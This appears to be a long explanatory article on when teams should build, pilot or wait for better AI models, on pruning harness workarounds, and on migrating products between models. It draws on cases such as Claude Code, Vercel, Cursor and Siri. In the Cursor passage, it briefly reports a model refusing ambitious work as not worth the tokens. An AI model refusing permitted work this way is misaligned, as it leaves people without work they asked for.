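Now take a project that would need 24 months at today's speed, with T = 6. The result depends on whether the team can change tools after it starts:

| Plan | Total time |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 24 months |
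| Wait 8.8 months, then start with the tools available by then | 17.5 months |
| Start now and upgrade once, after about 9 months | 14.3 months |
| Start now and upgrade continuously | 11.5 months |

The last figure comes from adding up the work done as the team's speed doubles every T months. By month t, the team has completed (T/ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1) months' worth of work at today's speed, which reaches 24 when t is about 11.5.

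Waiting beats starting now only if the early work cannot be upgraded. Even one upgrade makes starting immediately faster, because whatever the team does in the first nine months, it won't have to do later. A reader of Mollick's essay similarly objected that, unlike a starship's crew, who cannot fit a new engine on the way, a team can switch to a new model mid-project and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem.

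The calculation also assumes that better AI speeds up the whole job. Suppose lawyers marking up agreements and clients approving the product take up half of the 24 months, and neither gets faster. Even the best-timed wait then saves only about half a month. The doubling times in the previous section can't be used as T either, because they track the length of task a model can complete, and T has to track how fast this team gets through its work.

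Waiting on a mistaken forecast can save little time or even delay the project. If the team waits 8.8 months expecting T to be 6, but T turns out to be 12, the project takes 23.2 months in all, barely less than if the team had started at once. If progress stops when the wait begins, the project takes 32.8 months.

Mollick himself had doubts about the calculation. A person who waits for AI learns nothing in the meantime, and he could have an AI build teaching games only because he had spent years building them himself. Waiting can also become an excuse never to start, and a person who waits misses the pleasure of doing the work. The forecast could also be wrong. He advised people not to take the calculation too seriously, and said he would not let it stop him from doing something he wanted to do.

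He still thought anyone planning a long project should ask how much better AI will be by the end of it, and whether the task will still mean the same thing. He added that people who had spent less than ten hours trying to get work done with the best current model probably didn't know enough to judge.

Early work can also show that a project isn't worth doing, whether by people or AI. If the contract team talks to ten clients and finds that none would let software negotiate for them, it can drop the project without waiting or building anything. Its assistant should take a few months to build, well below the 8.7-month limit, so the calculation favours starting now even with tools that never improve.

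### A model of deploying, piloting and waiting

The wait calculation measures only time, whereas *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) compares the money a firm can expect from deploying an AI system now, running a pilot or waiting. The paper is purely theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the paper's subject.

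The model has two periods, now and later. AI has a value of m₀ now and an uncertain value M later, which the firm learns only then. The firm has a skill level, k₀, which includes its data, its tests and its staff's experience. In each period, a use of size A earns A × skill × the value of the AI. Full deployment costs I, which the firm cannot recover. Later earnings count for slightly less than present ones.

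The firm chooses one of the following:

- **Deploy.** It pays I, earns money at once and adds d to its skill. Later, it gains only a share ρ of any improvement in AI. This share is the upgrade capture, the part of a later model's improvement that an existing product gains without being rebuilt.
- **Pilot.** It pays a smaller amount p, earns nothing now and adds l to its skill. Later, it sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that is profitable.
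- **Wait.** It pays nothing and learns nothing, then makes the same choice later with its original skill.

Suppose A, k₀ and m₀ are all 1, deployment costs 2, and later earnings count 90% as much as current ones. A pilot costs 0.1 and adds 0.2 to the firm's skill, while deployment adds 0.1. Later AI is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. For the contract team, 1 might stand for $100,000, so deployment would cost $200,000 and a pilot $10,000.

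If the firm deploys, it earns 1 and pays 2 in the first period, for a loss of 1. In the second period, it expects to earn 0.9 × 1.1 × (1 + 0.5ρ), so its expected total is −0.01 + 0.495ρ.

If the firm runs a pilot and AI improves to 2, it can later pay 2 to earn 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, a gain of 0.4. If AI does not improve, deployment would earn only 1.2, so the firm drops the project. The pilot is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.08.

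If the firm waits, it earns at most 2 at a cost of 2, so waiting is worth nothing. Deploying is worth more than piloting when −0.01 + 0.495ρ exceeds 0.08, which requires upgrade capture (ρ) above 0.18.

Now suppose the outlook for AI improves, and the two possible later values rise by 0.5, to 1.5 and 2.5. Every option becomes more valuable, but the pilot gains more than deployment does unless upgrade capture is fairly high:

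| Choice | Later AI worth 1 or 2 | Later AI worth 1.5 or 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, upgrade capture 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Deploy, upgrade capture 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Pilot | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.23 |

Under the second forecast, deployment needs an upgrade capture above 0.36 to beat the pilot. A firm with a capture of 0.3 should deploy under the first forecast but run a pilot under the second, even though the second is more optimistic about AI. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. It arises because a firm that runs a pilot can use all of the later improvement if it decides to deploy, while a firm that has already deployed gets only the share it can capture. In Tewari's simulations, though, faster expected progress first lowers the threshold and then raises it.

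Pilots are also valuable when AI might improve a great deal or hardly at all, and the firm can decide whether to deploy after finding out. If later AI were certain to be worth 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, even a firm that had run a pilot would earn only 1.8 from a deployment that costs 2. It would not deploy, and would lose the 0.1 it spent on the pilot. The value of deploying would stay the same, because it depends only on the average.

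### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is competition. A contract team that spends a year on a pilot may lose customers to a rival. Tewari suggests correcting for this by subtracting the cost of entering the market late from the value of piloting and waiting. If that cost is 0.05 in the first example, the pilot is worth 0.03 and the threshold falls from 0.18 to about 0.08. But the correction treats the cost as fixed, so it doesn't capture a race, in which each firm's best move depends on what the others do.

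The model also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. In both the example here and Tewari's simulations, the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment. That could be true if the pilot is a careful experiment and the deployment is too rushed for anyone to learn much, but a team often learns more from real customers than from a trial. If the firm in the first example learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot would be worth −0.01, and the firm should deploy whenever its upgrade capture exceeded about 0.02.

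The model also assumes that a firm cannot rebuild its product after deploying it. In the first example, rebuilding at the full price of 2 would never pay. But a firm that has already trained its staff and connected its systems might have to replace only the software. If it could do that for 0.5, deploying now would be worth 0.26 even with no upgrade capture, compared with 0.08 for the pilot. Programming agents are making software cheaper to rebuild, which strengthens the case for deploying now. But they may also make the first deployment cheaper for firms that wait, so the overall effect is unclear.

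Tewari lists other simplifications in the model. It uses one number to represent everything about AI, although AI models improve unevenly across tasks. It also assumes that there are only two dates, that the firm can afford any option and doesn't mind risk, and that building a product that benefits from AI upgrades costs nothing extra. A team therefore shouldn't expect to calculate its own threshold precisely. Tewari's model is more useful for identifying what a decision depends on, such as whether a rival could launch first or whether the lessons from a pilot would still apply to later AI models.

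### Running a useful pilot

In Tewari's model, a pilot is worth its cost only if it leaves the firm better able to use a later AI model. A polished demonstration may not do that. The contract team would learn more by using a pilot to find out which documents clients are willing to share, which exceptions need a lawyer's judgement and how to score a negotiation. Those findings would still be useful after the AI model changed. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot, since otherwise it can become a permanent expense.

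For the negotiating assistant, the team could ask two clients for records of 20 finished negotiations and have the model draft each reply without sending it. The team might agree to launch if lawyers would send every reply unchanged in at least 18 of the 20 negotiations, and to stop if neither client wanted the product after seeing the drafts. If the result fell between these, the team could keep the 20 cases and rerun them on the next model at very little cost.

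Ramp did something similar with testing software that Claude Fable wrote, running the new version alongside the existing one for a few weeks and comparing the results. Sengottuvelu had chosen a part of the system that customers never see, and he looks for other cases where a fault could do only limited damage. The Claude Code team pilots features on Anthropic's own staff and, Willison reports, releases only the ones that staff keep using. This is an easy way to find out what people want, though Anthropic's staff are probably more skilled with AI than most customers.

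### Tuning today's system or waiting for the next model

Teams face a smaller version of the same choice once a product is on sale. Suppose the contract assistant passes 86% of its tests and the team has a free month. The team can improve the prompt and harness, or work on something else and expect the next model to bring the same gain. Pike described this dilemma in 2024, when teams were wondering whether to improve one prompt by another 5% or work on the user interface while they waited for GPT-5.

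The main argument for waiting is Cherny's estimate that the next model will wipe out a gain of 10–20%. He offered this as a rule of thumb in an interview and gave no measurements. Researchers who debated the question in 2025, after GPT-5 came out, gave other reasons to expect little from tuning. Reinforcement learning now draws out much of the ability that users once needed clever prompts to find, at least on the kinds of task it covers. When a model failed to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, its reasoning often looked too shallow for any harness to help. And a good prompt for one task can take so much skilled work that part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it.

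Others argued that developers move on to the next model before anyone has properly explored the current one. People discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. In three years, they will presumably have found uses for today's models that nobody has thought of yet, so a sceptic's inability to name one now is weak evidence that none exist.

One way to settle this would be to give the best model from a year ago the best possible setup and see whether it matches today's models. Nobody has done this thoroughly, and earlier results are mixed. METR found no significant gain on software tasks when it replaced its own harnesses with commercial ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised harness could save as much money as about two years of falling prices. AISI found that a larger token budget lengthened the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks by about as much as 13 months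 of progress would. In the 2025 debate, one guess was that very heavy spending on inference compute might match 6 to 12 months of progress.

These results may differ because the gain depends on how much effort has already gone into a kind of task. Developers have trained their models intensively for programming and built good harnesses for it, so an outside team may find little to add. Even some of the sceptics accepted that models might have more hidden ability in ordinary office work, where results are hard to check automatically. Others replied that models may simply be worse at such work, in which case a high error rate doesn't mean that a better setup would help. Tuning would probably help more with contract review than with programming, but the team can find out only by testing.

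Some tasks may not need a better model. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Colin Raffel asks whether people need a model that can settle mathematical conjectures when they only want a taco recipe. He cites reports that small open models with a good harness can run on an ordinary home computer and now come close to the leading commercial models of late 2025 as programming agents. He suggests that for some tasks, the past year's progress may mainly have reduced the effort of managing the model.

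But low use of a model is weak evidence that it has hidden abilities. OpenAI has described a gap between what models can do and what people do with them. In a February 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Evans read this as a way to avoid admitting that the product had no clear market. If lawyers don't use the contract assistant, the team should find out whether they need it before spending a month on the prompt.

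The team can also estimate how long a gain must last to cover its cost. Suppose it reviews 400 contracts a month, a month of tuning costs $15,000, and each additional correct report saves a lawyer an hour of corrections at $100. The first repairs raised the pass rate from 60% to about 86%. That is about 104 more correct reports a month, worth $10,400, so the work pays for itself in about six weeks. It would be worth doing even if the next model made it unnecessary six months later.

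A further 4 points would be worth only $1,600 a month, so the gain would have to last more than nine months to cover its cost. If Cherny is right about the next model, the gain won't last that long, and the team should spend the month on something else.

Some improvements, such as the tool that fetches missing documents, will last, but an elaborate prompt explaining how indemnities work may soon be useless. In a talk to startups, Cherny recommended deleting custom instructions every six months and restoring them only where the model keeps failing, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026).

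The team can run each remaining failed contract ten times. If the assistant gets a contract right four times, the model already has much of the ability it needs, and a checker or a clearer instruction may make it reliable. Kim and colleagues found that most of the gain from an improved harness came from cases like this. If the assistant fails all ten times despite having every document, tuning is much less likely to help, and the team can set the contract aside and retry it on the next model.

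## Keeping a product easy to change when models improve

Some of the work that raised the contract assistant's pass rate to 86% will be useless on a later model, and some may do harm. The team can't be sure in advance which parts those are, so it needs to build the product in a way that lets it remove any part, test the result, and put the part back if necessary.

### Parts that lose value and parts that keep it

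As models improve, a product no longer needs the instructions, tools and checks that work around their weaknesses. It still needs the parts that supply what training cannot, such as a private document, a client's permission or evidence that the product works.

| Part of the contract assistant | Why the team added it | Likely fate with a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Five review steps in a fixed order | The old model skipped steps | Removable, and possibly harmful |
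| The same rule in the prompt and a tool description | The old model overlooked it | Removable |
| Tool that fetches incorporated documents | The model has never seen them | Keep |
| Limits on what the assistant may send or change | The client decides this | Keep |
| Marked-up test contracts | The team has to know what works | Keep |
| Full record of every review | Lawyers may need to trace a mistake | Keep |
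| Second model that checks cross-references | The first model sometimes gets them wrong | Depends on how hard the contracts are |

Permissions last longest if software enforces them. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a blog post by leehanchung, argues that read-only access should be a setting of the tool rather than a sentence in the prompt. The contract team's ban on contacting the other side is in the system prompt, where somebody tidying up for a new model could delete it. The ban is safer if the assistant also has no tool for sending email. The analyst Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, similarly warns that instruction files often mix security rules with old workarounds. Anthropic offers a command that helps developers shorten these files, but Ashley found no evidence that it can tell the two apart.

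### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for removing workarounds is older than today's language models. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, described a recurring pattern:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
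4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computation for search and learning.

Most computer chess researchers, for example, tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Computer Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and Sutton saw it in speech recognition and computer vision too.

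Developers now apply Sutton's lesson about research to harnesses. Early programming assistants cut a project's code into pieces and chose in advance which ones to show the model. According to Raykar's *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, newer ones give the model a tool to search the code. This design improves as models get better at searching, whereas the older one was limited by its method of choosing pieces.

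leehanchung describes a workaround that outlived its purpose. In 2024, the engineer Lance Martin built a research assistant at a time when models could not use tools reliably, so a fixed procedure split each report into sections and had the model write them in parallel. He later rebuilt it with agents that used tools but kept the parallel writing. The agents did not coordinate, and the reports came out disjointed. They improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

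The reply to Sutton starts from his second step, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A client who has to sign a contract this month needs an assistant that works now. Raykar accepts this and recommends building the workaround but making it especially easy to remove. The repairs to the contract assistant paid for themselves in about six weeks, so even a part that lasts only until the next model can be worth building.

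The lesson also has little bearing on many parts of a harness. A tool that fetches the master agreement doesn't control how the model thinks. Training also won't do everything around the model. Raykar's examples of what it leaves out include retrying failed requests and good interface design. leehanchung expects later models to make almost all harness code unnecessary. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, expects developers to keep writing it, but for jobs that were too hard for earlier models to attempt. Either way, the team will have to replace individual parts often.

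### Removals that companies have reported

The software company Vercel had an internal agent, d0, that answered staff questions by writing database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* shows that the old version had 17 specialised tools and the new one had two, one to run commands and one to run queries. The new agent found what it needed by searching the files that described the company's data.

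| Average over five test questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered successfully | 4 | 5 |
| Time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Steps | About 12 | About 7 |
| Tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, a difference of only one question. The old version spent 724 seconds on that question before failing, more than half of its total time. Excluding that question, the new version was still about 2.6 times as fast. Vercel's code lists the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, before and after, so the test shows that the old tools no longer suited that model, not that a model upgrade made them unnecessary. Vercel also says the change worked only because clear, consistent files already described its data. A contract team whose agreements are badly scanned and inconsistently named shouldn't expect the same result.

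An engineer at Anthropic tried to simplify a harness that builds whole applications using a planner, a generator that wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested each feature. Cutting the harness back drastically made the results worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while this work was under way.

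With the new model, the generator no longer needed to work feature by feature, and it ran coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built less ambitious applications. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but ran it only after the generator had finished. For simple applications, the evaluator was now a waste of money. In a music production program, which took about four hours and $124 to build, it still found serious gaps, including a record button that didn't record. The article reports the engineer's own judgements, not scores from repeated runs, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

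In late 2024, the harness for Cursor, a programming tool, showed the model any errors after every edit, gave it more lines when it asked to read too few, and limited how many tools it could use in one turn. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, say that most of this is gone. They test changes on real users as well as on benchmarks, partly by measuring how much of the agent's code is still in the project after a fixed time. In one such test, a more expensive model for summarising the context made almost no difference, so they dropped the idea.

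Claude Code has changed even faster. In the February 2026 interview on Versolexis, Cherny said there was "no part of Claude Code that was around six months ago". Better models are only part of the reason, since he also described constant rewriting in response to users. A part that the model no longer needs may still be useful to the people who supervise it. For example, when models became less likely to open the wrong files, the team stopped displaying each file the agent read. Some users objected that they wanted to see these details, so the team added a setting that restored them.

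Removing part of a product because a new model has started doing its job can hurt performance if the model doesn't yet do that job well enough. In September 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself without being told to, and tried relying on these instead of Devin's own memory system. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), performance fell because the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details.

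### Building parts that come out cleanly

Osmani's rule is to add an instruction only after a real failure and remove it when a capable model makes it redundant. The contract team can follow this by keeping each workaround in its own file, with a switch to turn it off and a note listing the contracts that made it necessary. Without the note, the team will probably forget within a year why the prompt mentions schedules and be afraid to delete the line.

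The larger pieces also need to be separable. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that first ran everything in one container, an isolated software environment. If the container failed, the record of the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the record of events, the harness, and the workspace where the model runs code. A new harness can now read the old record and continue, and the model's code cannot reach passwords because they are kept outside the workspace. Many sessions could also start without waiting for a workspace, which cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%.

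The contract assistant's team can similarly store client documents, permissions and finished reviews outside the harness, in formats that don't depend on the model. The team can then replace the whole review loop without moving any client data.

### What to do when a new model comes out

With the parts separated, the team can follow the same procedure for every release:

1. Run the old set-up unchanged on the new model, and rerun it on the old model for comparison.
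2. Run a minimal set-up, with only the tools for fetching and searching documents and a short instruction.
3. Starting from the full set-up, remove one part at a time and put it back before removing the next.
4. Compare the pass rate, cost and types of failure for each version.
5. Remove everything that seems unnecessary, and test the result on contracts that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Release the new version to a few clients and keep the old one ready.

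The third step is an ablation. Suppose the contract assistant has three parts in question. A checker has a second model verify every cross-reference, the clause list keeps the review from stopping early, and the fixed steps tell the model what to do in what order. The team runs each version three times on its 50 tuning contracts and counts a contract as a pass if at least two runs succeed. All the results here are invented:

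| Model and set-up | Passes | Gained and lost, compared with the full set-up on the new model | Cost per contract | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, full set-up | 43 | – | $1.00 | 5 misread indemnities, 2 others |
| New model, full set-up | 41 | – | $1.30 | 6 missed conflicts between clauses, 3 others |
| New model, minimal set-up | 40 | 6 gained, 7 lost | $0.75 | 7 wrong cross-references, 3 others |
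| New model, no checker | 34 | 0 gained, 7 lost | $1.00 | 7 wrong cross-references, 6 missed conflicts, 3 others |
| New model, no clause list | 41 | 1 gained, 1 lost | $1.10 | 6 missed conflicts, 3 others |
| New model, no fixed steps | 47 | 6 gained, 0 lost | $1.25 | 3 others |

The checker still helps, but the fixed steps now do harm. These two effects nearly cancel out, so the full and minimal set-ups score almost the same. If the team had stopped after the first step, it would have concluded that the new model was slightly worse and cost more. After the second, it might have decided that the three extra parts did nothing.

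The types of failure suggest why. One fixed step is to compare each clause with the client's list. The new model follows this literally and never compares the clauses with each other. The clause list adds 20 cents to each review but no longer affects the pass rate, because the new model finishes its reviews without it.

Luck could still explain some of this. A split as uneven as six to none arises by chance one time in 32, so with three removals the chance of at least one such split is about one in 11. The fifth step therefore needs fresh contracts. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) also allowed for chance in an ablation, running most versions of one harness four times and treating differences below 0.035 as noise. In that harness, removing one part also disabled two others that depended on it, so the experiment measured the effect of losing all three. Because parts can depend on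 each other in this way, the contract team should test its final combination as a whole. If the version with only the checker passes 47 contracts at $1.05 each, all seven sets of runs will have cost about $1,100.

Pass rates can hide rare but serious errors. On 241 simulated science tasks, *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) therefore also counted the errors each part of the harness was meant to prevent. With the full harness, no tasks contained the errors its check on actions was meant to block. Without the check, 30 tasks did, and 16 tasks ended in a fatal mistake that hadn't with the full harness. The experiment ran each reduced harness only once, but a contract team should also count the errors each part is meant to prevent, because a version that passes one more contract isn't an improvement if it sometimes shows one client's documents to another.

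For the release, the team could send 40 of the month's 400 contracts to the new version and have lawyers check every report. It should decide in advance what result would make it switch back, such as ten or more faulty reports. With that limit, if 14% of the new version's reports were faulty, the same rate as the old version's, the team would switch back by mistake about 5% of the time. If 30% were faulty, it would switch back about 80% of the time. A trial this size can detect a bad release, but it's too small to prove a modest improvement. Cognition kept the old Devin available to users who preferred it, and the contract team can do the same while the provider still offers the old model.

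### What breaks when a product changes models

The simplest failures come from changed settings. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a product adjusts the settings for how varied its answers are, and it no longer lets developers fix how many tokens the model uses for thinking. It also splits text differently, so the same text takes up to 35% more tokens, as Ashley points out. A 40,000-token contract could become 54,000 tokens, and a harness with an unchanged limit might stop a review it used to finish.

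A team can delay such changes by pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a model instead of the newest one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends a few canary cases, which are tests chosen to show quickly when a model's behaviour has shifted. These tests matter because a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of relying on version control alone.

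Pinning a product to one model version works only until the provider withdraws it. Tursio, which makes software for searching company databases, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and got a year's notice when OpenAI withdrew that model. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI withdrew with three months' notice. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

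GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and did not infer what the old prompts left out. When asked about a trend "over time", for instance, it failed to put the results in date order. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software could not read. After Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test. GPT-4-32k's earlier 100% pass rate came partly from tuning, since Tursio had adjusted its prompts on that model until they passed, and almost any other model would have failed a few tests. But even small losses matter in this kind of product because each search makes 33 requests to a model on average. If one request in a thousand went wrong, about 3% of searches would contain an error.

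Verint, which sells software for call centres, had an easier time when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Verint started with 11 approved models and dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format. Of the other nine, six gave clearly more correct answers than the old model with essentially the old prompt, although one of the six needed examples of the right format. Verint also tried to improve the prompt for one of the new models, by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better overall. Its product uses a single prompt to answer from supplied texts, and the model it was replacing was small and old, so almost any replacement was likely to help.

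Studies that move prompts between models show that some prompts transfer much better than others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles and tried them on other models. The prompt that most improved the model it was optimised for made five of the seven others worse, while a different prompt improved all seven. A large gain on one model may be a sign that the prompt fits that model too closely. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

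A newer model can also do worse on a particular task with the same prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) had successive versions of models judge how relevant a passage was to a search, and compared the results with human judgements. Whether GPT-5 Mini did worse than GPT-4o Mini depended on the prompt. With one prompt, agreement with the human judgements fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini. With another, which used a list of questions about each search, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

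A better average can also hide new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than its predecessor did, but Yu and colleagues found that it got wrong 5.7% of the cases the older version had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign, such as low confidence, that identifies these cases across many kinds of task, so the team still has to compare results contract by contract.

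The relevance study also gives the team reason to be careful with its own scoring, which uses a second model to judge whether the assistant's explanations are correct. If the team upgrades both models at once and scores then fall, it won't know whether the assistant got worse or the judge became stricter. The team should upgrade one at a time and check any new judge against the lawyers' verdicts.

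### Supporting models from more than one developer

A product that can switch between model developers has an alternative when a model becomes too expensive or unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. But developers train some models with their own harnesses, which makes those models harder to use in other harnesses. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who confirmed this for the Codex models.

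For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to add and remove, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Heule and Katz say that either kind of model can use either method, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and causes more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the method it learned in training, along with instructions specific to that model, and spends weeks adapting the harness to each new model.

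Cursor's account of adapting its agent to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what that work involves. The team renamed tools to resemble commands the model had learned in training. They also found that deleting instructions about talking to the user during a task improved the model's code. An instruction not to waste tokens had made the model refuse ambitious work, sometimes on the grounds that it wasn't worth the tokens. GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse on Cursor's tests when the harness didn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it. OpenAI had measured a drop of only 3% for the closely related GPT-5, though on a different benchmark. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says that asking a Codex model to announce its plan can make it stop before it finishes, although other models are commonly given that instruction.

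But a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in up to five harnesses each on three sets of computer tasks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three sets, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these leads were only a few tasks, but the choice of harness could still reverse the ranking of the models. On the hardest set, which had 63 tasks, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31 in a harness called OpenHands, but Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38 in one called PI.

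Li and colleagues traced part of this to how each harness handles errors. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT usually set its own limits. OpenHands stops a run after the model repeats the same faulty request several times. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which tended to leave out a required part of the request. Costs also varied, with GPT's tasks averaging $4.66 each in PI and $19.94 in another harness, where it solved fewer of them.

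The contract team can keep one set of test contracts, documents, permissions and records for all models, with separate instructions and tool formats for each. Even so, supporting another model developer means more testing. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 16 models a year. If testing and adapting to each model takes a week, supporting both companies would take about 16 weeks a year, compared with about nine for Anthropic alone.

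A cheaper arrangement is to tune the product for one developer's models and test one other model every few months as a backup. If the team has to use the backup, it should switch between contracts, not halfway through reviewing one. Heule and Katz found that a model taking over mid-conversation has to work from a history full of another model's tools, and its first response is slower and more expensive because the new provider has none of the earlier text stored.

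## Products that bet on future capability

Cherny's advice to build for the model six months away comes from a product that succeeded. Apple made a similar bet on Siri, its voice assistant, but announced new abilities before they worked reliably and delivered them more than a year late. Anthropic, by contrast, built Cowork only after its model could do the job.

| | Claude Code | Cowork | Personalised Siri |
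|---|---|---|---|
| Ability the product needed | Writing most of an engineer's code | Doing everyday computer tasks for people who don't program | Finding facts in a user's messages and acting across apps |
| What worked at first | Running commands, and about 10% of its creator's code | Most of the job, for people willing to use a terminal | Two-thirds to 80% of requests, in Apple's own tests |
| Promise made in advance | None that its creator mentions | None that its creator mentions | Delivery within about a year |
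| When the ability arrived | Late 2025 | Before launch | September 2026, as a beta |
| Cost of the delay | Little | None | A $250 million settlement, not yet final |

### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. To learn how to call its models from his own code, he wrote a chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says he chose a terminal because it was the easiest thing to build. He then let the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run commands on his computer and asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script that got the answer from his music player, which he hadn't thought it could do.

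The model was still poor at programming. Early users mostly had it run command-line tools such as Git, which tracks changes to code. Some had it write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, because mistakes there do less harm. Even so, about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used the tool on the day of its internal release. Late in 2024, when the company was deciding whether to launch the tool publicly, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw the usage chart and asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it.

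At the public launch in February 2025, Claude Code wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code, according to the Versolexis transcript. He says it has written all of it since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That was about nine months after the launch and 14 months after the first prototype, so even the best-known example of building for the model six months away took longer than that. The dates are approximate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reports that Cherny said in June 2026 he had written no code by hand for about eight months, which would put the change slightly before Opus 4.5.

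Waiting for a better model carried little risk for Anthropic, because one person had built the first version in a couple of days and it was already useful for running commands. This was an example of capability overhang, which Cherny calls "product overhang". The first users came for an ability the model already had, and only the later growth depended on a better model. A startup whose product does nothing useful until the next model arrives is making a much riskier bet.

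The product's history is also less deliberate than the advice suggests. Nobody asked Cherny for a terminal program, and he calls its origin accidental. He expected the terminal to be only a starting point, and as late as early 2025 he would have predicted that it would last another three months.

Most of this account comes from Cherny, who has an obvious interest in it. The Versolexis transcript is machine-made and may contain errors, and the Platformer interviewer discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Some of the claims about Claude Code's effects also need qualifying:

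- Anthropic reported that its code output had grown about eightfold compared with 2021–2025. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code rewards quantity over quality.
- Cherny said an engineer had used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in six days instead of about a year. Lichtenberg points out that the engineer had created Bun and knew it better than anyone.
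- Cherny has called coding "solved", but he told Platformer that he meant the fairly simple programs he works on. In the large, complicated codebases of some customers, the model still makes mistakes.

Outside tests, such as those by Li and colleagues, compare Claude Code with other harnesses, but they can't show how much of Claude Code's growth came from better models and how much from Anthropic's constant work on the product.

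### Cowork

By February 2026, Anthropic had also released Cowork, which runs the same agent as Claude Code in an ordinary desktop app. Cherny says the idea came from watching users. One person was monitoring tomato plants with Claude Code, and another had used it to recover wedding photos from a damaged hard drive. People with no interest in programming were going to the trouble of installing a terminal program, so Anthropic knew that the model could do such work and that people wanted it.

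An engineer built the first version in about ten days. Much of the new work went into protecting users who might not notice a dangerous command. The agent runs its code in a virtual machine isolated from the rest of the computer, and the app guards against deleting files.

In the Platformer interview, Cherny describes having Cowork book eight flights and five hotels. It made one mistake, choosing a hotel that cost about $5,000 a night. Getting 12 of 13 right is impressive, but he still had to check the bookings. He could spot a $5,000 room at a glance and ask Cowork to change it, though a flight on the wrong date would have been easier to miss.

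### Apple's personalised Siri

Apple (2024) announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in June of that year. Some of the most ambitious were for Siri. A user could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight in a message or email, then check it against live tracking data. It would also understand what was on the screen and take hundreds of new actions in and across apps.

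The first Apple Intelligence features were due that autumn, and others "over the course of the next year". But the announcement was inconsistent about whether Siri could already take the new actions. The main text said it "will be able to", while a picture caption said it "can now".

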